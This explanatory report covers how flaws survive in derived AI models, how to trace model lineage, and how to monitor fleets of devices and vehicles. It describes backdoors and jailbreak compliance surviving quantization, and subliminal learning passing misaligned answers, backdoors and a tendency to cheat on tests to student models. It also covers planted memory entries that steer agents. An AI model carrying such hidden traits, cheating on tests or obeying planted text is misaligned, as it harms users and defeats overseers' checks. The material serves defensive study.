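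A product with a good parser could use most of Qwen's replies, while one that expected clean JSON would reject nearly all of them, so a company has to test its parser too. When Qwen2.5-1.5B always chose its most likely next token, it failed every weather request, but the average hid this because it succeeded on every calculation, email and to-do request.

The models ran without quantization, so compression did not cause these failures, though it would probably make them worse. The researchers did not execute any of the commands or fine-tune the models, and fine-tuning can help a great deal with formats. In a function-calling test, Wang and Bagci found that 68.4% of the errors caused by damage to the model were format errors. In 77.4% of those, the model had still picked the right function and arguments.

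### How a base model's flaws survive

Quantization keeps each weight close to its old value, and fine-tuning mainly changes behaviour that its examples exercise, so a flaw that the examples never exercise will probably remain. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, will probably remain too. A developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the training or the tests.

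Quantization made Kaya's Llama model more cautious, but it still complied with about three-quarters as many jailbreak prompts as the original. Kadadekar examined several compressed models for the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that helps determine whether a model refuses. In every copy, even those that had stopped refusing many requests, this direction had a similarity to the original's of more than 0.97, where 1 means identical. A change in a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism behind the original behaviour is gone.

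Some flaws appear only in the copy, so testing the downloaded original would not reveal them. Kaya and Chen and colleagues both cite earlier attacks in which researchers prepared a model that behaved well at full precision but misbehaved once someone quantized it.

### Subliminal learning

In distillation, a student model learns from its teacher's outputs, which a developer can inspect before training. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this inspection can miss some of what the student inherits, an effect they called subliminal learning. They released the work in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

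According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers told GPT-4.1 to prefer a certain animal or tree, had it write data consisting only of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Training on code also passed on the preference. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from one student's reply to a user who had had enough of her husband.

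The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation. An instruction to love owls pushes the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by learning the same push, and it then acquires the love of owls too. In a different model, the push that best reproduces the numbers may have little to do with owls.

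Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, linked it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but in only 13% when given no system prompt.

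Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this account in November. They tuned the training step size separately for each add-on size and found that the smallest add-ons transferred traits most strongly. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Other ways of keeping a student close to its original weights also strengthened the effect. App developers often use small add-ons because they are cheap and change the original model less, so this finding is awkward for them.

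A shared base model helps hidden traits pass from teacher to student, but it isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with very small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% beat the controls, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between models of different sizes was similarly weak, which is reassuring for the usual distillation from a large model to a small one. The risk is greater when a developer trains a copy of an open model on text from another version of the same model. Q-resafe also uses this arrangement, though Chen and colleagues did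 not test for hidden traits.

A student model can inherit more than a preference for animals this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills, backdoors and a tendency to cheat on a test also transfer, but does not establish how much this matters in production. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that misalignment passed even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored it, so inspecting that text for the teacher's words would not help. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also picked up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original trait. Testing only for the teacher's known flaw could therefore miss a related one.

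### What to retest after each step

A safety test of a base model can reveal flaws that its descendants may share. Shared flaws are one reason many devices can fail together. But the test doesn't show that any descendant is safe, because each step in making one from the base model can remove a safeguard or add a behaviour.

| Step | What may change | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Refusals in either direction, exact formats, rare facts | Harmful and harmless requests, and complete commands, in every format shipped |
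| Pruning | The same, depending on which weights go | The same tests, plus rare facts the product relies on |
| Fine-tuning | Refusals, and behaviour far from the training task | Harmful requests inside and outside the product's subject |
| Distillation | Safeguards the student never learned, traits of the teacher | Everything, as for a new model, plus the teacher's known flaws and related ones |

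Companies often combine these steps, so the last test has to cover the finished build, including its guardrails, parser and usual system prompt. The software that runs the model can also affect its answers. Abbas and colleagues found that a model using one 8-bit method gave different answers depending on which other prompts the computer processed at the same time.

The most informative test gives the same prompts to the original and the derived model and compares how often each one refuses. A change on a single prompt means little, since Kaya's 8-bit copies received a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts while their overall refusal rates hardly moved. Including an 8-bit copy as a control shows how much change to expect from chance. Checking a sample of the labels also helps, because both phrase detectors and AI judges make mistakes that can look like effects of compression.

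Repeating a full safety evaluation for every build would be too expensive for many companies. Kadadekar proposes a cheaper first screen that measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. On the audited models, it flagged all ten of the most suspect copies for full testing (the nine described above and one borderline case) and marked 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. Kadadekar set the screen's threshold using those same copies, so a company would have to recalibrate it for its own models. The company would also need to know which model its product came from and have that original for comparison.

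## How can anyone tell which model is inside which product?

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular open-weight base model, and the backdoor survives in many of the models that other developers have made from it. A hospital wants to find every product it owns that contains one of these derived models. It has several hundred products to check, including a dictation program, a tool that drafts discharge letters and a chatbot on its website. Its purchasing records list products and vendors, but not models.

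The hospital would start by listing the products that contain any model, and even this is hard. A records program that it bought in 2021 may have gained a "summarise" button in a later update, without a new contract or entry in the records. Staff may also have downloaded models themselves, as the plumbing firm's employee did.

Next, the hospital would ask each vendor which model it uses. The maker of the letter-drafting tool may rent its language features from a second company, which rents a model from a third. Some vendors announce new suppliers. Clari/Salesloft announced in 2026 on its *Trust Center*, a website for customers of its sales software, that Ada Chatbot and 1Mind had become subprocessors, meaning outside companies that handle customers' data. The announcements refer customers to a separate FAQ but don't name a model. Other vendors may treat their suppliers as a trade secret.

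A vendor that names its model may give a name it made up. "ClinicWriter 2" could be a fine-tuned version of a compressed copy of the flawed model, and the vendor may know only which file it downloaded. The answer can also go out of date within days if a provider replaces a hosted model with an affected one.

The hospital would probably be unable to tell whether many of its products contained the flawed model. It would have to decide which of them to investigate first, presumably those that could injure a patient, before it could start removing the model.

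### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a customer can search its SBOMs instead of writing to every vendor. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued in 2023 that these lists should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

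In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI. The fields fall into seven groups: the SBOM itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. The fields about models would help the hospital most.

| Field | What the hospital could learn | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Name and producer | What the model is called and who made it | A new developer can choose a new name |
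| Version and timestamp | Which release the product contains | Goes out of date when the model changes |
| Hash value | Whether the file is identical to a known one | Doesn't match altered copies |
| Description, including lineage | Which earlier model it came from | Depends on what the producer knows and reports |

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so the hospital can use it to find exact copies of the flawed model under any name. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the hospital needs the lineage information to find models derived from the flawed one, such as quantized or fine-tuned versions. The G7 group also includes a field for relationships between components, which can record that one is largely derived from another.

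The organisation that fills in the list, called the SBOM author, does not have to be the product's maker. A customer could generate the list with a scanning tool. An author without access to the model file should mark its hash as unknown. The hash will often be unknown for hosted models, because the product's vendor never receives the file.

Two months later, CISA published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which it wrote with 17 partner organisations. It applies to all software, including AI, but adds no fields specific to AI. It recommends accepting any widely used format that programs can process, and names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two in common use. SBOM authors should state whether they don't know a missing entry or are withholding it. This would help the hospital, which could press a vendor that is withholding a name but would have to look elsewhere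 if the vendor didn't know it.

Each new version of a product should have a new list. CISA acknowledges that this is difficult for hosted software, which may change so often that the lists overwhelm both sender and recipient. It suggests that vendors could supply snapshots automatically through a programming interface.

Both documents are voluntary, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act separately requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. CISA wants customers to be able to rule out a flaw if their list doesn't mention the flawed component. That works for ordinary software libraries if the list is complete, but less well for models, because a list can correctly name "ClinicWriter 2" and omit the models it was derived from. CISA also lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, and a vendor might decide that this includes model weights.

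A digital signature on the list proves who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but the contents may still be wrong. The list also doesn't show whether a descendant has inherited the backdoor. The G7 group considered a field for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help customers judge the damage a compromised product could do. It left the field out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. The group also warns that an SBOM is not enough by itself. Customers have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories, so somebody must first publish an advisory about the base model.

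### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, is the best public record of which open-weight models were built from which others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models there. It uses links that developers recorded to connect each model to its parent, whether the developer fine-tuned the parent, quantized it, attached a small add-on or merged it with another model.

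One family tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tuned versions. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some other families span nearly 40 generations.

Long chains are a problem for the hospital because one missing link hides every model below it. If developers recorded a random 90% of links, a search would find only about 59% of the descendants five links away (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Laufer and colleagues could count only recorded links, so they don't know how many are missing. They also treat different sizes of a developer's model as separate families, even though these may share training data and flaws.

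Derived models tend to have less documentation than their parents. A model's main document is its model card, which describes its uses, performance and risks. About 67% of all models had one, as did nearly all models with recorded relatives. But a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards whose wording suggested that a program had generated them. A hospital that reads the card of a distant descendant may learn little about how the model was made.

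Licences are an unreliable clue too. Across 320,065 links between parent models and their derivatives, the licence changed in 15%, usually to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence requires developers to pass its terms on with any derived model, yet when the licence on a Gemma descendant changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't include those terms. The new licence no longer gives an obvious sign of the model's origin. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

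The study also compared the models' descriptions and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Fine-tuning seems to change models in similar ways, for example by moving them from many languages towards English only. This comparison used listed traits such as language and task, so it doesn't show whether models with the same parent share a backdoor.

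### Testing whether one model descends from another

When records are missing, a statistical test can compare the models themselves. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only sending prompts to each model and reading its replies. The test works because a fine-tuned model usually still behaves much like its parent.

The tester sends the same short, random prompts to both models and records the first token of each reply. The prompts avoid familiar phrases such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete in the same way. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

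μ = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester measures how often the suspected child agrees with several control models that are known not to be its ancestors. For each control model *i*, with similarity μᵢ to the suspected child, the null hypothesis is that the suspected parent is no more similar than the control:

H₀: μ ≤ μᵢ

The test reports a match only if it rejects this hypothesis for every control. Suppose the suspected child agrees with the flawed model on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap this large. A correction for multiple comparisons keeps the overall risk of a false match by chance at 5% or less.

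Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, a range that includes many models small enough for phones. Between 90% and 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true matches. If 20 of the hospital's products contained descendants of the flawed model, the test would miss two to four of them at the same rate. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of reported matches than in the study, because descendants of the flawed model would be rarer among the hospital's products than derived models were in the test set.

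The 5% limit covers only errors caused by chance in the choice of prompts. Two independent medical models may agree often because they learned from similar data, and a tester who used general chat models as controls could wrongly conclude that one descends from the other. The controls should therefore be models with a similar purpose to the suspected parent. The test can also miss real descent if a developer has fine-tuned a model heavily or deliberately changed its answers to hide its origin. Nikolić and colleagues did not try to counter such deliberate changes.

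The hospital is looking for descendants of a single model, so it can collect the answers of the flawed model and the controls once, then reuse them for every product. But many products don't let customers send arbitrary prompts. The letter-drafting tool may add its own instructions to every request and show only the finished letter, so the hospital would need the vendor's help to reach the model directly.

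*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for whether a suspected model descends from an original model, based on the order of the original's training examples. Later examples partly overwrite the influence of earlier ones. Developers shuffle the examples at random, so an unrelated model's behaviour should not correlate with that order. If the suspected model's behaviour does, it probably descends from the original. The test can also work from text that the suspected model has produced, which suits products that hide their models. However, the tester needs a record of the training order, which the hospital would have to get from the base model's developer.

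### Registries, identities and permissions

When a model can act in other systems, its access may matter more than its origin. A company can control that access without identifying the model. It can keep a registry of its AI agents and assistants that records who is responsible for each one and which systems it can use. It can also give each agent its own identity, so that logs separate the agent's actions from those of employees and an administrator can cut it off without locking anyone else out. Finally, it can grant that identity only the permissions the agent's job requires, which security engineers call least privilege.

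OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program access to another, supports much of this. Salesforce, whose software many companies use to store customer records, uses OAuth for outside programs that it calls connected apps. An administrator or another user with enough privileges must first approve the app, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025). The app then presents a token, which is a string of characters, instead of a password. (These tokens are unrelated to the ones language models read.) A token can be limited to certain kinds of data or action, and an administrator can revoke it without changing anyone's password.

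The list of approved apps acts as a simple registry, though it names the app and not the model inside it. The tokens are also a weak point, because anyone who steals an ordinary OAuth token can use it. Salesforce would then see what looked like a trusted app working normally.

### The Drift breach

Attackers exploited this in August 2025 through Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn visitors' enquiries into sales leads. Drift's owner, Salesloft, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant found that the attackers had got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

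Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google's investigators advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

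Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Drift's systems held tokens for all of them, so the attackers didn't have to break into each one, exploit a flaw in Salesforce or trick the chatbot with a prompt. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers also stole tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

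The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its losses. It had put Drift on its website so that visitors could contact the company. On 17 August, the attackers used Drift's access to export the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the text. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. Salesforce and Salesloft first told Cloudflare about the breach on 23 August, three days after they had revoked Drift's access tokens.

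A chatbot that passes on enquiries has little need for permission to export every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside apps the least access they need, never to let vendors use administrator accounts, and to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. The address restriction could have stopped much of the theft, since Drift's genuine traffic came from a published set of addresses and the attackers connected from others. Drift had its own user account, which helped with the clean-up because Cloudflare could disable it and revoke Drift's credentials.

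Nobody told the software company Elastic that the breach had affected it, but it investigated because it knew it used Drift. It found that the attackers could have read one email account. For this investigation, Elastic needed to know where it had connected Drift, but not which model Drift ran.

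## How can a fleet be monitored without watching every device?

A maker that knows which model its product contains still has to find out how the model behaves in use. Suppose the phone at the plumbing firm sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises a message. A customer writes that they will not be home on Tuesday, the summary leaves out the "not", and a plumber drives to a locked house and blames the customer. The phone records no error, because the summary is a fluent sentence of the right length. The vendor never sees the message, because the phone processes it locally.

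### What a maker can collect

Makers have five main ways to learn about failures in a fleet (all the devices or software installations that run versions of one product), but any of them could miss the dropped "not".

| What the maker collects | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash and error counts | Software that stops, commands that another program rejects | Wrong answers in the right format |
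| Samples of interactions | Errors that a reviewer can recognise | Rare errors, and errors that only the user could spot |
| User reports | Failures that annoy or frighten people | Failures that people don't notice or blame on something else |
| Disagreement between model and user | Rewritten drafts, undone actions, overridden steering | Errors made while the user trusts the model or isn't watching |
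| Records kept on the device until an incident | The events leading up to a known failure | Failures that never cause the device to save its record |

Crash and error counts are the easiest telemetry to collect and reveal little about the user, but they can miss even violent collisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly involved Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed under a driver's supervision. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that Tesla received data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report. To send data, the car also needed a mobile signal and an antenna that had survived the impact. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on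 customers to report crashes.

Reviewing samples of interactions can reveal failures that cause no crash. Former Tesla workers who labelled video from customers' cars told Reuters about near misses with children and cars passing a school bus with its stop arm out, according to a letter from two US senators (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). But people can review only a tiny share of what a fleet does. If one summary in a million drops the word "not" and a team checks 10,000 summaries a week, it will find an example about once every two years.

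User reports work well when a failure is obvious. Drivers complained to both Tesla and NHTSA about cars that braked suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead of them, as the regulator noted when it closed an investigation into the problem. Reports work less well when the failure is hidden, as it was for the plumber, who had no reason to suspect the phone.

A maker can also log each time a user corrects the model, or run a model in the background and compare its choices with the person's. Both methods fail when people stop paying attention, which is also when they most need protection. NHTSA could establish how the driver responded in 135 of the Autopilot crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, so the car could record little or no disagreement. An override also doesn't always mean that the driver disagreed with the car. In 55 other crashes,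 the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

Cars carry event data recorders, which save data from the moments around a crash. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025), a December 2024 rule requires them to record more than the previous 5 seconds before a crash. A phone could similarly keep its last few requests and let the user attach them to a complaint. This protects privacy well, but someone has to notice a problem before the device overwrites the record.

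A device can check for some wrong answers itself. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested an offline assistant that answers questions from a stored set of documents on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. One check measures how closely the question matches the best passage in the documents and withholds an answer if the match is poor. Its score is how often it rates a random unanswerable question as more suspicious than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The check scored 0.97 when the documents didn't cover the question's subject, but only 0.68 when they covered the subject and lacked the answer, which is when a user is most likely to believe a wrong answer.

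To find errors nobody notices, a maker can run questions with known answers on real devices, or pay volunteers to compare summaries with the original messages.

### How long does a rare fault take to appear?

A device-day is one device in use for one day. If a fault occurs with probability *p* on each device-day, and device-days are independent of each other, the chance of not seeing it in *n* device-days is:

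(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 0.05. That happens when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

n ≈ 3/p

A fault with a one-in-10-million chance of occurring per device-day takes about 30 million device-days to find. A million devices accumulate that many in a month. No laboratory could run a test that long, so the fleet is the best means of finding rare faults, provided the maker hears about them.

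If users or devices report only a share *r* of the faults, the maker learns of a fault with probability *rp* per device-day, and the rule becomes n ≈ 3/(rp). When *r* is 1%, detection takes a hundred times longer than if every fault were reported.

| Devices in the fleet | Time to a 95% chance of one report, if every fault is reported | The same, if 1% of faults are reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82 years | 8,200 years |
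| 100,000 | 300 days | 82 years |
| 1 million | 30 days | 8 years |
| 100 million | 7 hours | 30 days |

Low reporting also means that more people suffer the fault before anyone investigates. By the time the maker has a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, the fault will have occurred about 300 times on average, compared with three if every occurrence led to a report. One report rarely convinces an engineer that the model is to blame, and for a 95% chance of at least five, the average rises to about 900. If nobody notices the fault, *r* is zero, and a larger fleet exposes more people to it without making a report more likely.

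Conversely, if a maker has seen no fault in *n* device-days of reliable monitoring, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate *p* is below 3/n. Testing an update on 10,000 devices for a day, as in a staged rollout, can therefore rule out only faults more common than about one in 3,300 device-days.

The weak assumption here is that device-days are independent. A fault that appears only in snow won't show up in summer, however many cars are on the road. Ten thousand phones in one country may all use the same language, so a fault that affects only another language would never appear on them. A maker should therefore count the different conditions its devices have run in, as well as the total device-days.

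### Counting faults without collecting everyone's data

Federated analytics lets a maker learn about a fleet while leaving the raw data on the devices. The maker sends each device a query, such as whether the user undid an action by the assistant that day. The device computes the answer from its own records and returns only that, and a server adds up the results. The maker learns how common the problem is but doesn't see the text that caused it.

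Even a yes-or-no answer can be sensitive, for instance if the question is about a health app. Differential privacy adds random noise to the results to limit how much anyone can learn from them about one device. A method has privacy level ε (epsilon) if changing one device's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

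The simplest method is randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Each device tells the truth with a certain probability and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 1, the probability of telling the truth is e/(e + 1), or 73.1%. Any single "yes" could easily be false, but the server knows how often devices lie and can correct the total:

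estimated faults = (yes answers − 0.269 × devices) ÷ 0.462

The divisor is the gap between the two probabilities, 0.731 − 0.269.

Suppose a fault affects 200 devices in a fleet of a million. Without the fault, the server would expect about 268,940 false "yes" answers. The fault raises that by only 92, while chance alone typically moves the total by 443. Dividing by 0.462 gives the standard error of the corrected count:

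√(1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269) ÷ 0.462 ≈ 960 devices

The maker can't distinguish 200 affected devices from none, because the fault would have to affect about 1,900 devices, or two standard errors, to stand out clearly.

If the same 200 devices were affected every day, repeating the survey daily for 30 days with fresh noise would cut the standard error to about 175, which is still nearly as large as the number of affected devices. The privacy levels of the 30 surveys would also add up to 30, which is hardly any protection. A larger fleet helps if the fault affects the same share of devices. In a fleet of 100 million, the fault would affect 20,000 devices and the standard error would be about 9,600.

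Most of this noise is unnecessary. It is so large because every device adds its own. If a server instead adds up the true answers and then adds noise once, it can provide the same ε with a standard error of about 1.4 devices, which makes 200 affected devices easy to detect. But this requires someone to handle the true answers.

| Where the noise is added | Standard error at ε = 1 | Whom the user has to trust |
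|---|---|---|
| On each device | 960 | The software on the device |
| On the maker's server | 1.4 | The maker, which holds every true answer |
| After secure aggregation | 1.4 or slightly more | The protocol, and enough honest devices taking part |
| Inside secure hardware | 1.4 | The chip's designer, and the code running on the chip |

In secure aggregation, pairs of devices agree on random numbers. One device in each pair adds the number to its answer and the other subtracts it. Each altered answer looks meaningless on its own, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. Each device can also add a little noise that doesn't cancel, so that the total contains the right amount of noise. The protocol must still work when devices drop out halfway. A server that controlled most of the participants could work out the answers of the rest.

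Secure hardware is a sealed part of a server's processor, designed so that even the server's operator can't read it. It receives the true answers, adds the noise and releases only the total. This is simpler, but a flaw in the chip could expose all the true answers.

Either of these seems better than randomized response for finding rare faults if the vendor already controls its devices' software. However, none of the methods can count a fault that the device doesn't recognise. For example, a phone can count undone actions, but it can't count missing "nots" unless something on the phone detects them.

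### Remote attestation

A server can use remote attestation to check which software a device is running. The device needs a security chip that holds a secret key. As the device starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it, and the chip stores the results. To check the device, the server sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with the stored hashes, and the server compares the hashes with those of approved versions. The random number prevents an old reply from passing as a new one.

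If the hashes cover the model's weights and its filters, a maker can use attestation to find out which devices still run a faulty version and whether an owner has replaced the guardrails. A phone can also use attestation to check which code secure hardware is running before sending it a true answer.

Attestation can't establish whether the approved model behaves well. The summariser that drops "not" would pass every time. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis gave their offline assistant a new set of documents with a valid signature but false contents, then asked it 30 questions it had previously answered correctly. It got none right, and 14 of its answers repeated the planted falsehood. A device in that state could pass attestation, because its publisher had approved every file on it.

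Devices with identical software can also come to behave differently. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on robots and other devices that learn by writing lessons from past tasks into a local memory, while their weights stay fixed. Anything an agent reads can end up in that memory, including text that an attacker has planted. When the agents kept everything, planted entries steered them 75% of the time. A method that also scored each entry by its origin reduced this to zero. A maker could include the memory in the attestation, but every device's memory is different, so the maker would have no approved hash to compare it with.

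### The US crash-reporting order

Regulators depend even more than makers on what other people tell them. NHTSA has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021 under a standing order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires three years after it was issued that April. European law also requires reports of serious incidents.

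The order distinguishes between Level 2 driver assistance, where the car steers and controls its speed but a person must supervise, and automated driving, where the system does all the driving in at least some conditions. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes on public roads if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
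|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Smaller damage, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly |
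| No impact | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Companies that fail to report face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order has led to useful investigations. Four crash reports prompted NHTSA to examine Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced driver-assistance system, on about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare. FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the view or gave a warning only immediately before impact. NHTSA began a more detailed stage of the investigation in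 March 2026. Without a central place to collect reports, it would be hard to recognise a pattern in nine crashes among 2.4 million vehicles.

The same case shows how slow and incomplete reporting can be. One of the crashes, on 28 November 2023, was fatal. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the warning system the next day. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

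NHTSA began auditing Tesla's crash reporting in August 2025, after finding reports that arrived several months or more after the crash. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for a history of outages in Tesla's databases and its flow of vehicle data, and about faulty communication parts in the cars. Monitoring software can fail too, and from the outside a failure can look like a period without crashes.

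Comparisons between companies are unreliable for a different reason. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with good telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Most cars with Level 2 systems are privately owned, and a maker with poor telemetry may never hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Both the detection rule and any estimate of a fault's rate need a number of device-days. Without one, nobody can tell from the reports alone whether a company with 50 crashes is doing better than one with 20.

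The public sees less than the regulator because companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. In a letter, Senator Markey's office complains that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details. The office also objects to Tesla's own safety statistics, which count a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. A crash eight seconds after a driver took over would fall within the order's window but not Tesla's.

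The order mostly does not cover failures without serious consequences. Carrier Management (2026) reported about 100 minor crashes involving a Tesla feature that lets people move a car around a parking area with a phone app. Nobody was hurt, no airbag went off and no vehicle was towed, so crashes like these would not meet the order's threshold for driver assistance. The order also does not require companies to report illegal manoeuvres that don't involve a crash, such as a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus. In November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's robotaxis from doing this, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

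NHTSA considered these gaps in May 2026, when it sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies, and mileage because the order is meant as an early warning rather than a scorecard. It can still demand mileage once it opens an investigation, and it also reads complaints and news reports. This is a reasonable defence of the order as a way to find defects that injure people, but it is less convincing for faults like the school-bus violations, where waiting for a reportable crash could mean waiting for a child to be hit. Reporting mileage would also take little work, since robotaxi operators presumably track it already.

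NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a planned rule on assessing automated driving, which would include measures for tracking safety outcomes.

### Is it easier to monitor one or two general agents?

A developer that runs a general agent in its own data centre can log every action, unless it has promised not to, so it doesn't need to sample, wait for complaints or add noise to a count. Another model can read every log as it arrives. When the developer discovers a new kind of failure, it can search months of old records to see how often it happened before. The vehicle data show a similar difference. NHTSA finds that automated driving systems usually have better recording and telemetry than driver assistance in private cars, and their crash reports are generally prompt and detailed.

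The disadvantage of a single agent is that it encounters fewer situations. An agent that runs purchasing for one company accumulates only 365 agent-days a year. By the detection rule, it would have to run for about 82 years to have a 95% chance of showing a fault whose probability is one in 10,000 per day. In a fleet of a million devices, a fault that common would occur about 100 times a day.

Counting days is somewhat unfair to the agent, which may take 10,000 actions in each of them. But those actions share the same instructions, suppliers and stored memory, so they provide much less information than 10,000 actions in different places. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they interview many people from the same household or village. If *m* observations have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

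m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

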